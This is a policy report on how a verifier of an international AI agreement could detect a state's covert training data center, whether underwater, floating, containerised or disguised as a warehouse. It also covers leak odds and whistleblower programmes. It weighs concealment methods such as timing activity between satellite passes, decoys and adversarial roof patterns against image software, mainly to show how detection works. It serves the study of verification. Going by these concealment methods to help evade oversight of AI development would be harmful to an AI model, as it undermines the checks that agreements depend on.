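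But the formula assumes a steady current, and on many coasts tidal currents slow down and reverse about four times a day. If the water stood still for an hour, 200 MW would warm a 10-metre-deep layer by about 1 °C over the densest layout, but by only 0.2 °C over the 9-hectare layout. A satellite would have to pass at the right moment to detect either rise.

The comparison with natural variation is also too strict, because a cluster stays in one place while most natural warm patches come and go. Averaging 16 clear images could reduce random variation to about a quarter, which would raise the current needed to hide the cluster to about 0.7 metres per second. The tide would blur the signal by carrying the warm water back and forth, so a verifier should test the method at known outfalls before relying on it. Even then, it would only be useful for checking a suspected stretch of coast, since Landsat's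 pixels are about as wide as the whole cluster.

### Listening for transformers

Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, so the hum is at 100 Hz in China and Europe and 120 Hz in North America. Teague and colleagues estimate that the pods together would produce 127 to 147 decibels at one metre, on the scale used for underwater sound. An offshore wind turbine is louder, at about 156. For their estimate, they took the noise that a 1 to 2 MW transformer makes in air, converted it to an underwater level, subtracted what the hull would muffle and added up the noise from all the pods.

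Sound fades with distance, and the study uses a standard approximation for shallow water:

loss in decibels = 15 × log<sub>10</sub>(distance in metres)

The hum must reach a sensor at about 75 decibels to be detected, so it can lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. That puts the maximum detection distance between 3 and 60 km. The researchers narrow this to 5 to 20 km because shallow water weakens distant sounds more than the formula accounts for.

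That correction explains why the upper figure fell, but not why the lower one rose. The noise estimate could also be off by 15 decibels either way, which would change the range by a factor of ten. The figure for background noise comes from a deep-water site, and coasts are usually noisier. Ten more decibels of background noise would cut the range from 5–20 km to about 1–4 km. The calculation also assumes an alternating-current supply, and the equipment for a direct-current cable would sound different.

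Even a site 20 km offshore is inside a country's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. The US Navy's seabed microphones can detect submarines hundreds of kilometres away, but they rely on a layer of deep water that carries sound unusually well, and pods in 35 metres of water are far from it. A verifier would therefore have to get sensors close to the coast. Aircraft can drop sonobuoys, which are floating microphones with radios. Two sonobuoys can locate a source, but each runs for only up to eight hours, and dropping them without permission would be risky.

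A verifier who heard the hum would have to identify its source. Ships' generators, oil platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all hum at the same frequencies. A source that never moved and matched no declared installation would be suspicious, but one sensor could not establish that. Teague and colleagues suggest confirming it with a small underwater drone, whose sonar could image the whole cluster in a few passes. An alert navy could hear such a drone, so they think the agreement should provide for these surveys.

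Acoustic and thermal detection both get much weaker as the cluster shrinks. Five pods drawing 10 MW would be 13 decibels quieter than a hundred pods, which cuts the acoustic range to about a seventh. If the five were spread over the same width as the hundred, a current of less than 0.01 metres per second would be enough to hide their heat.

### Cable ships, shipyards and the shore

Installation is easier to observe. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and Teague and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A crew can switch the transmitter off, but radar satellites can still detect a steel ship. Analysts already compare radar images with AIS records to find ships that have stopped transmitting, mostly to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

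The study also recommends watching the yards that could make the pods. It assumes that the work requires submarine-building skills, which 14 to 17 countries have, and that 20 to 30 yards are suitable. This probably understates how many builders could make the pods. Water pressure at 35 metres is a small fraction of what a military submarine has to withstand, and a harbour engineering company built the Shanghai site. The researchers expect the limit on suppliers to weaken if factories start producing pods in series.

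Cable-laying also has innocent explanations, since offshore wind farms need heavy cables. If a state finished the work before an agreement began, the verifier would have only old ship tracks and radar images to search. It could still check whether each cable's capacity matched its declared purpose, and ask for a sonar survey where it didn't.

The study concentrates on the sea, but Natick and the Hainan site both get their electricity by cable from land. A cluster drawing 150 to 200 MW this way would need a large coastal substation, and the grid operator would see the load. Offshore wind would only partly avoid this, because its output varies with the weather and a cluster training without interruption would need backup power from shore.

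### Why repairs are the main obstacle

Large training runs are interrupted often. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Newer systems may be more or less reliable, but this is the most detailed public record they could find.

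On land, a technician fixes many of these faults by hand, for example by unplugging an optical connector, cleaning it and plugging it back in. Nobody can do that inside a sealed pod, so Natick's operators left failed servers switched off. The lack of repairs matters more for AI training than for ordinary cloud services, because one bad link can hold up all the other chips. A nitrogen atmosphere may reduce chip failures, but the researchers expect it to do little for the optical links, which are perhaps the least reliable part.

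The network also has to connect the pods. In one reference design, 8,192 GPUs need 256 switches to connect the servers and another 36 to connect those switches to one another. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have many more switches, with fibres running between pods through watertight connections.

An operator could install spare chips and links instead of repairing broken ones. As a rough guide from the Llama figure, if every interruption had permanently disabled a different eight-chip server, Meta would have lost a fifth of its chips in 54 days. The real loss would be far lower, because software can clear many faults by restarting the job. If one interruption in ten permanently disabled a server, the cluster would lose about 2% of its chips in 54 days, or some 14% in a year. Replacing them would be expensive, but a state that cared mainly about secrecy could afford it.

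The case against underwater training depends on how many faults need hands-on repair, which the number of interruptions alone doesn't show. The researchers say a state could install spare capacity instead of relying on access for repairs, though this would cause severe delays. If the state raised pods for repair instead, ships would keep returning to the same patch of sea, which a verifier could notice. Subsea Cloud, an American company, says it can retrieve a pod in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

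### Data centers on barges and ships

A floating data center is easier to repair than a submerged one, but it is in plain view. With seawater cooling, though, it doesn't need the rows of fans that analysts normally count.

No large floating data center operates yet, according to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026). The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries hopes to build the first, with two 50 MW units on a river in Texas. *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026) gives a projected start of 2028, but no tenant has signed up and the shipbuilder has no firm order.

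The table adds four other designs, with details from gCaptain's *ABS and Samsung Heavy Industries Advance 50 MW and 200 MW Floating* (2026), Bureau Veritas' *Seatrium's Floating Data Center*, Uko's *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (2026) and Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*.

| Design | Power | Form | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
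| Samsung Heavy, Texas | 2 × 50 MW | Units moored by a riverbank, on grid power | Basic design nearly complete |
| Samsung Heavy, larger version | 200 MW | Floating unit | Approved in principle |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | Barge at a jetty, no engine | Approved in principle |
| Kraaken | 100 MW | Movable ship with its own power plant | Planned |
| Atomarine | 75 to 100 MW per barge | Barges beside a gas-fired power vessel | Company concept |

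With recent chips, a single 50 MW unit could hold the equivalent of about 59,000 H100 chips, which is more than enough for the training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that Parshall calculated.

The Texas units would be no harder to find than a building on the bank. They need a grid connection, and according to Cho Jin-kyun, an engineering professor quoted in Voltgrid News, power and communication lines still have to come from land. A Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK designed its data center to be moored in ports for similar reasons. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) lists access, telecommunications and independent power as the main difficulties farther out at sea.

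A ship could nevertheless power and cool tens of megawatts of computing equipment by itself. The largest container ships already use seawater to cool engines of more than 50 MW. Removing 50 MW of heat takes 1.2 cubic metres of seawater a second if the water warms by 10 °C. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro to bring 50MW floating* describes a version of the 50 MW design that can run on fuel cells supplied with liquefied natural gas.

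A standard gas carrier, which holds around 174,000 cubic metres of liquefied gas, could power a 50 MW data center for about nine months with gas turbines or 14 with fuel cells. That is long enough to complete a large training run without refuelling. The data center would need 55 MW of electricity, with 10% added for cooling and losses. To produce it, turbines would use about 630 cubic metres of liquefied gas a day and fuel cells about 400. If a small supply vessel carrying 7,500 cubic metres delivered the fuel instead, it would have to visit every 12 to 19 days.

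Such a ship couldn't disappear. It would be one of a limited number of very large vessels, most of which have known owners, routes and cargoes. It would use up hundreds of cubic metres of its gas cargo a day while sitting still, which gas carriers don't normally do between ports. Its exhaust would contain 20 to 32 tonnes of CO2 an hour, above Tanager-1's detection limit over land, though dark water reflects less sunlight and makes the measurement harder. A shipyard would also have had to fit it out with tens of thousands of chips.

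A verifier could start by listing large ships that stay in one place for months, then check each one's purpose. Outside territorial waters, the verifier's ships and aircraft could legally come close enough to measure a ship's heat and exhaust. Boarding would normally require the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies.

### Containers on land

Containers are the smallest movable units, and their capacity varies widely. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a 12-metre container that holds about 100 H100e, draws 0.1 MW and has outdoor cooling like that of many shops and offices. Subsea Cloud advertises a 6-metre container of about 1 MW, with servers immersed in a cooling liquid, but Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that any are running. Seatrium's barge uses much larger self-contained modules.

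| Unit | IT power each | Units needed for 10 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-metre container, air-conditioned | 0.1 MW | 100 |
| Natick vessel, about the size of a 12-metre container | 0.24 MW | 42 |
| Subsea Cloud container, 6 metres (advertised) | 1 MW | 10 |
| Seatrium module | 5 MW | 2 |

Newer racks would reduce the number of containers needed. Natick's vessel had room for 12 racks. Twelve of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would draw more than 1.2 MW and provide about 1,900 H100e, so eight containers, each holding 12 of these racks, could make up a 10 MW cluster.

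Putting the computers in containers doesn't reduce the heat they produce, however. A container releasing 1 MW into the air needs fan openings of 12 to 20 square metres, up to two-thirds of the area of a 12-metre container's roof. Eight or ten such containers would need a cooling plant as large as any other 10 MW site's. They would also draw 12 to 14 MW in total, about the peak load of two ordinary distribution lines. A trailer-mounted gas turbine could supply that power instead of the grid, but without a pipeline it would need about three tanker loads of liquefied gas a day.

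Conventional training also requires the containers to stay close together, so a hundred small ones would form a compact block connected by cables.

To move the cluster around, the operator would have to prepare several places with enough power and cooling, and each would be another site for the verifier to find. The chips also do no work while they are being moved, so a four-day move every month would reduce the cluster's computing time by 13%. Satellite photographs of each suitable place, taken every few days, would still show the containers at one of them.

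Using containers eliminates most on-site construction. Factories can build and test them out of sight, and trucks can deliver them to a paved yard that already has a power supply. A verifier who relied on spotting construction might have only a few weeks' notice, or none. The verifier would do better to watch sites that could supply 10 MW or more, regardless of what is there now.

Chips are harder to find when they are switched off. A container of switched-off servers needs no cooling and looks like any other container, so a state could keep a stockpile in a warehouse and connect it later. None of the sensors described so far would find it, so the verifier would have to rely on records of where the chips went after they left the factory.

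## Can disguise and decoys defeat imagery analysis?

A state could also leave a covert data center above ground and disguise it, prevent good images of it, or build decoys elsewhere. No published study has tested any of these methods on a data center, so the evidence comes from physics, weapons programmes and research on recognising vehicles and factories. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment "under-investigated". They consider satellites reliable for finding sites above 10 MW, but that figure comes from a single analysis of data centers that nobody had deliberately hidden.

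Military analysts distinguish between denial, which hides the truth from an opponent, and deception, which makes the opponent believe something false. At a 2002 Pentagon briefing reported by DVIDS, the US military's media service, an official called denial "the basis for a successful deception", because a lie is convincing only if the truth is already hidden. A data center disguised as a warehouse won't fool analysts if they can see that its power line and heat are wrong for a warehouse.

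| Method | What it can change | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguise | The look of the building, cooling equipment and substation | Electricity use, total heat, any water use |
| Image denial | Views of short events and fine detail | The building, its heat, its electricity use |
| Decoys | Adds false buildings or false heat elsewhere | Every signature of the real site |

### Converted warehouses and factories

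*Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) reports that software can detect large warehouses relatively easily in free Sentinel-2 images, though simpler programs may confuse their roofs with the surrounding paving. It is much harder to tell what a building contains. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used satellite images to confirm the locations of very large American data centers by their standard designs and campus layouts. However, the researchers already had the addresses, and a state converting a single old factory into a data center would not have to use a standard design or campus layout.

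Cooling equipment is a better clue. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers would look odd beside a 2,000-square-metre building but might not beside a factory 20 times as large. The verifier would have to judge whether the amount of cooling suits the building's supposed purpose, since a chip factory needs a lot and an ordinary warehouse needs very little.

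A sham factory would also need the parts of a real one. *Aperture* (2026) introduces a collection of satellite images of 800 industrial sites for software that recognises facilities by their components, since steel and power plants have recurring working parts. A verifier could use the same idea to check a state's declaration. If the state lists a site as a steelworks, the images should show furnaces, raw materials and finished steel leaving. A warehouse is an easier disguise because it needs only loading bays and trucks, but ordinary warehouse operations would not explain a 100 MW power draw or heat given off all night.

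### Why the heat still gets out

An operator could put the cooling equipment under a roof or behind screens. This would not always look suspicious, since some ordinary data centers have no visible cooling equipment. But enclosing the equipment doesn't reduce the heat it gives off.

Suppose a 100 MW site occupies a converted building 300 metres long and 200 metres wide. If all the heat left evenly through the roof, each square metre would have to release about 1,700 watts, more than it receives from the midday sun. At Masley's minimum rate of heat loss, 10 watts per square metre for each degree, the roof would have to be about 170 °C hotter than the air. Even at three times that rate, it would have to be more than 50 °C hotter, day and night. Air or water therefore has to carry the heat out of the building.

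With air cooling, the 1,200 to 2,000 square metres of exhaust openings would form a band 1.2 to 2 metres high around the building's walls, and the incoming air would need openings too. A satellite directly overhead might miss these openings, but one looking from an angle could photograph them, and a thermal camera could detect the warm surfaces around them. Enclosure also tends to trap warm exhaust near the intakes, which makes the cooling equipment use more electricity.

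### What happened at Tarmiya and Yongbyon

Iraq's Tarmiya plant is the closest historical parallel to a disguised 100 MW data center. Iraq built it to enrich uranium with electromagnets, which takes a great deal of electricity. FAS counts the plant among Iraq's successes against Western imagery analysts. It had no security fence, because the large military zone around it made one unnecessary. It also had no visible power supply. Inspectors later discovered that an underground cable fed it from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away.

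A substation of that size could supply a data center with 107 to 125 MW of IT power. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They write that its size surprised the United Nations inspectors who uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

Tarmiya is weaker evidence that a state could hide the heat. Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, so the plant may have been drawing much less than full power. Iraq also built a facility there for recovering uranium from used parts, with triple filters to keep traces out of the air. A data center's operator could not use filters to contain its heat.

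Analysts did better with North Korea's newest enrichment plant, at Yongbyon. Construction began in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. By June 2025, International Atomic Energy Agency head Rafael Grossi was publicly comparing the building to a known enrichment plant at Kangson. Lewis and Lair report in *A new enrichment plant at Yongbyon* that they had already been watching the site. They put the central hall at about 95 by 24 metres, or roughly 2,300 square metres, close to the floor area of a 10 MW data center.

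The equipment outside strengthened the suspicion. *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* reports that power supplies, emergency generators and cooling equipment appeared after the building's exterior was finished, and that part of the cooling system appeared to be running in early 2026. According to CSIS, an American think tank, Grossi listed power supply and cooling capacity among the similarities to Kangson in March.

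State media then published photographs of Kim Jong Un inside a new enrichment plant. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency identified the building by matching the photographs with satellite images. Its power and cooling had made a plain building suspicious, but the photographs from inside were the strongest evidence of what it contained. The analysts had a similar plant for comparison and were already watching a famous nuclear site. They would have neither advantage with a converted factory in an ordinary industrial district.

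### Is a disguised building easier than the seabed?

Teague and colleagues argue that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building presents an "even lower barrier" than putting it under water. They say equipment can arrive in normal shipments, staff attract no attention, and construction leaves little trace compared with a fleet of cable ships. They did not test this argument, and they accept that such a site may be easier to detect once it is finished.

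The argument's strongest point is that technicians in a converted factory can clean or replace a faulty connection within hours, which avoids the main obstacle to training under water.

Whether the claim about construction holds depends on the size of the site. A 10 MW conversion might need only some extra chillers and a stronger grid connection. A conversion as large as the Colossus 2 warehouse would need more than a hundred large cooling units and a very large power supply.

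Underwater pods are most visible while ships are installing or repairing them, whereas a disguised building gives off heat and draws power on land for as long as it runs, so the verifier has a new chance to notice it every day. A state that wanted to finish one training run soon after signing would probably find the building easier, but the building's advantage would shrink over many years.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, from judgement rather than experiment, that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if their operators actively conceal them, although they think sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

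### Hiding between satellite passes

Satellite orbits are predictable, so a military unit can calculate when a satellite will pass and keep its missile launchers under cover until it has gone. States also use this knowledge to show things off. Russia recently left a new bomber outdoors long enough for American satellites to photograph it, according to Princeton researcher Igor Morić in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

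The gaps between satellite passes are getting shorter. The Pentagon counts more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, including some with optical, radar and radio sensors, according to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). If each came within range of a given place once a day, one would arrive every three minutes on average. The gaps between usable images would be longer, because the satellites are not evenly spaced, clouds block cameras, and radio sensors take no pictures. Commercial satellites add to the coverage, and Morić calculates that together they could image every place on Earth every few hours.

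Even a gap of several hours between satellite passes would do little to hide a data center. A mobile missile launcher can drive to a new shelter in that time, but a data center takes months to build or convert and can't move. Its coolers also have to run throughout training, which lasts weeks or months. The operator could unload servers between passes, but trucks at a warehouse would attract little attention anyway.

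A state may also be able to keep satellite images from the public. During the 2026 war with Iran, the satellite company Planet announced a 14-day delay on images of parts of the Middle East. Such a delay would matter very little to a verifier looking for a building that will operate for years, and it would not affect governments with their own satellites.

A state can keep aircraft away more easily than satellites, because it can refuse permission to fly over its territory. It could try to blind or jam satellites, but that would be a violation if the agreement had a clause against such interference, like New START's. The interference would also suggest where the verifier should look.

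### Would decoys be worth building?

Decoys work well in war because they can be cheap and the enemy has little time to check them. According to Scientific American, Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways. A decoy data center, however, has to withstand months of examination.

A convincing decoy would be very expensive. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the capital cost of a real site with 237 MW of IT power at $9 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site would cost $3.8 billion. If the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment made up a quarter of this, a full copy without chips would cost almost $1 billion. To look active in thermal images, the decoy would also have to give off heat. Running 100 MW of electric heaters for a year would cost about $44 million at $50 per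 megawatt-hour, and the grid operator would see the load.

Checking the site would cost far less than building the decoy. A recent sharp image costs at most several thousand dollars, and even a $1 million inspection would cost about a thousandth as much as the decoy. The state could make a cheaper decoy by putting empty metal boxes on a warehouse roof. These might fool an analyst with a single photograph, but a thermal image taken at night would show that the boxes were cold, and the analyst could also look for a substation.

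The number of inspections may be a bigger constraint than their cost. If an agreement allowed ten a year, 30 decoys that passed the cheaper checks could occupy the inspectors for three years. But unlike an army that uses inflatable tanks, the state would have to explain why it had 30 undeclared sites that looked like data centers. The decoys would also draw more attention to the rest of its territory. It would do better to rely on the ordinary factories, bitcoin mines and data centers that already produce similar signatures.

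Faked images are a cheaper kind of decoy, since AI can alter a real satellite picture or invent one. They could mislead the public or a private analyst who relied on pictures found online. A verifier can protect itself by using its own satellites or buying images of the same place from independent companies.

### Fooling the software

A state might try to deceive the programs that sort satellite images before a person looks at them. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats such attacks as a threat to automated satellite analysis, but the physical experiments so far have involved vehicles seen from the air.

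Patterns that fool a program in simulation do not always work outdoors. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect in a physical test, though the test could not rule out an effect as large as the one in their simulations. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reduced a program's confidence outdoors, but the approach that worked best in simulation did not work best there. They attacked one older program and knew exactly how it worked, whereas a state trying to fool a foreign intelligence agency probably would not know how the agency's program works.

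Neither experiment shows whether anyone could hide a large building from a satellite. If someone could, the greatest risk would be in blind search, where nobody may look at a place the software has rejected. A verifier can reduce this risk by running several different programs and having people check a random sample of the rejected images. It can also search separately for new substations and unexplained heat, which a pattern on a roof would not hide.

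### Checking a suspicious building

Disguising a site is harder when analysts use several types of sensor, because the disguise has to work against all of them. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, analysts who added thermal images to ordinary ones concluded that a North Korean reactor believed to be dormant was probably running.

A disguise is even harder to maintain against a long series of images. The state has to keep it up during construction, on winter nights and on the day the cooling starts, and it can't change images that a verifier already has. At Yongbyon, analysts learned more from the order in which equipment appeared than they could have from any single image.

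The verifier should also avoid photographing a site on a regular schedule. The operator may know when a satellite will pass, but not whether it will photograph the site. Vantor, which sells some of the sharpest commercial images, can photograph a high-priority site 15 times a day and deliver an image in as little as 15 minutes. If a site's trucks disappeared or its fans stopped before every predictable pass, a few unexpected images could reveal the pattern.

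If analysts still suspected a building after studying the images, inspectors could enter it to check for computers. But Wasil and colleagues classify inspections among the methods that need the suspected state's approval. Iraq had to admit inspectors under the ceasefire terms after losing a war. An AI agreement would have to establish in advance when inspectors could demand entry and what would happen if a state refused.

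Without that right, a verifier might treat a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. At the 2002 briefing, the Pentagon official cited a CIA report that Iraq's deception had kept much of its weapons programme hidden. The head of the American search team later concluded that Iraq had already got rid of most of the weapons.

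## Would people, deliveries or network links give it away?

Even if a state can disguise a data center from satellites, the people who build it, maintain it and train models in it will know what it is for, and any of them could tell a foreign government. Trucks and network cables are less revealing, because a finished training center needs few deliveries and hardly any connection to outside networks.

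### Who would know?

The job figures that developers announce for new data centers give a rough idea of the workforce. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, expects about 600 construction jobs at its site in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, then about 70 full-time staff at launch and 175 over time. The trade magazine ENR gives the site's capacity as 100 MW, with room to expand to 300 MW. In Harwood, North Dakota, Applied Digital plans a 280 MW campus with more than 200 full-time workers, according to the radio station KFGO. That is 0.6 to 0.7 workers per megawatt, or roughly 60 to 70 for a 100 MW site. These figures exclude contractors, but they may be high because companies seeking local support have a reason to round up.

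Construction takes many more people. Another Applied Digital campus had 450 workers at the peak of building, according to STAND's *Ellendale, ND, A Small Town Shaping a Digital Revolution*. The campus's first building has a capacity of 100 MW, according to Construction Owners' *Applied Digital Opens First 100MW Data Center at North Dakota Campus* (2025). Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* forecasts more than 1,000 construction workers for a $3.6 billion campus in Louisiana. More people work on a site in total than at the peak, because concrete crews leave before electricians arrive.

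The size of the research team is harder to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, counts the people credited on three models. GPT-4 had 85 core contributors out of 287, Llama 3 had 222 out of 529, and Gemini had 712 out of 1,254. The companies defined these groups differently, and a covert project could do without the people who worked on products for the public.

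| Group | Number for a 100 MW site | What they would know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | 450 to 600 at the peak | The building has unusual amounts of power and cooling |
| Technicians and other site staff | 60 to 70, plus contractors | It is full of AI chips that run day and night |
| Researchers and engineers | Perhaps 85 to 700 | They are training a large model |
| Officials, buyers and security managers | Perhaps a few dozen | The state has not declared the site |

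On these figures, roughly 200 to 800 people would know that the site trains AI models, but only the officials would need to know that it breaks an agreement. The others might believe that the state had declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees check their employer's declarations confidentially, so that even those unaware of a violation could notice a false declaration. A public list of declared sites would let builders and technicians make the same check.

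### The odds of a leak

Suppose each person who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of revealing it in any year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. If N people know it for t years, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N × t</sup>

Doubling the number of years therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of people. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate p from three American secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 a year. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to a secret kept for five years, and adds a higher rate for comparison.

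| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 2.5 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.2% | 12% | 39% |
| 500 | 1% | 46% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 71% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If 500 people know about a site, the chance of a leak could be anywhere from 1% to 92%, depending almost entirely on p. Grimes's estimates of p could be too high or too low. They come from three secrets that all came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept overstates how often people leak. But Grimes also counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, when far fewer probably did, which understates the rate per person. The FBI case, which involved 500 people, is the closest in size to a covert data center and gave the highest rate.

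Staff turnover increases the number of people who could reveal the data center, because those who leave still know about it. If 15% of a staff of 500 left each year and the state replaced them, 875 people would know about it after five years.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* treats leaks as independent events at random moments, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Under a coercive state, everyone at the site faces the same surveillance and the same threat to their families, so if one person is too frightened to talk, the rest probably are too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state silences everybody and a 50% chance that people leak at twice the FBI rate. The average rate is unchanged, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people leaks within five years falls from 71% to 46%, and adding more people cannot raise it above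 50%.

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. Defectors have more to lose in a police state. A verifier can offer money and asylum, but it can't protect someone who is unable to leave the country.

Even so, fear and strict security did not keep the Manhattan Project secret from the Soviet Union, although the public knew nothing about it. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies, most of them motivated by ideology, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. A verifier would be in the Soviet Union's position, but a covert data center would give it far fewer people to recruit.

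### What 30 whistleblowers did

Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This suggests that technicians, researchers and officials are more likely to reveal a hidden data center than builders who saw only part of the work. At least 87% had moral reasons, and money played a part in 27% of cases.

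At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A training run can finish in a few months, though, so a tip might arrive after the model had been trained. Half also reported first to someone inside their own organisation. At a covert facility, an internal report would warn the state before any verifier heard about it.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays tipsters 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. An international inspectorate might not collect penalties, in which case it would need another way to fund rewards. The sample is a poor guide to whistleblowing in a coercive state, because 73% of the cases were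 American and every case in the sample ended in a successful report.

Willing sources may be more common in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that states would sign such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI, and that some of those people would report violations. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a former CIA officer, writes that many potential sources in AI have mixed feelings about their work, and that some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins.

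### Researchers who drop out of sight

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. A verifier could likewise check whether AI researchers have stopped publishing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to track. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

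But if an agreement banned the research, a stop in publishing would be weaker evidence of a hidden project, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too. Job changes would be more informative. If a dozen specialists in training large models left their companies for an obscure institute and moved to the same remote town, a verifier would have reason to be suspicious and would know which area to photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten include employment monitoring among the ways to locate a hidden site, but expect such clues to weaken as the site gets smaller.

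AI may also take over much of the research. Scher points out that a covert project now needs both experts and chips, but would no longer need the experts once AI systems could do the research. It would still need technicians, guards and officials, but hundreds fewer people might know about it.

### How two proposals rank the options

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on devices in or around AI chips, so they could not reveal a data center that inspectors had never visited. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The researchers don't rank these three, but they rate satellite images and inspections as only supplementary because a determined state could clearly get around them.

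The most detailed proposal is designed for whistleblowers whose phones and computers the state may be watching. Employees would regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, and everyone would stay equally long so that nobody stood out. The inspectors would ask only questions that both sides had agreed on, which would limit the risk to trade secrets. This could work well for a company's known staff, but a state would be unlikely to send technicians from a site it denied having. The visits would be more likely to reach researchers who also had a declared job, or suppliers' employees who had noticed something odd.

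Scher catalogues 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, eight of them for covert projects. They appear in descending order of priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits:

1. Secure channels for whistleblowers, with rewards, and asylum for their families.
2. Intelligence on organisations and people already considered high-risk.
3. Intelligence to identify unknown ones.
4. Interviews with researchers and officials.
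5. International search warrants and inspections.
6. Public statements by leaders that taking part is a serious offence, even under orders.
7. Polygraphs and research into better lie detection.
8. Sting operations against people willing to join or supply a covert project.

Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find them. Scher ranks inspections only fifth, despite a strong precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of any site with no right of refusal, though no state has ever requested one. Scher would also sponsor research into lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the technology.

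Both proposals give priority to human sources, but neither tests how well these sources work against a coercive state. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three layers is unclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible within a year, but the rating covers how soon a verifier could start, not how much it would find. The papers are also not independent, since Scher co-wrote *Mechanisms* and Baker co-wrote the study of whistleblowers.

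Koopmanschap and Barten put satellites first and treat whistleblowers as a complement, whereas Baker and colleagues do the reverse. They differ mainly because Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in satellites applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide, while Baker and colleagues assume a state determined to conceal a violation.

### Spies and intercepted messages

In a study of hidden nuclear stocks, the National Academies call human sources the surest way to find them. They expect few useful communications intercepts, because storing the material takes few people and little activity. A working data center should produce more communications to intercept, because its staff deal with faults every day, order parts, arrange shifts and talk to their families. Even an encrypted call can show that someone is in an unexpected place.

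But meeting a source in person is getting harder. Mulligan describes how AI can search camera footage, including footage from weeks earlier, for patterns that reveal a spy's movements. AI also makes false reports easier to produce, so someone who wants money can invent a secret data center and support the story with convincing documents and photographs.

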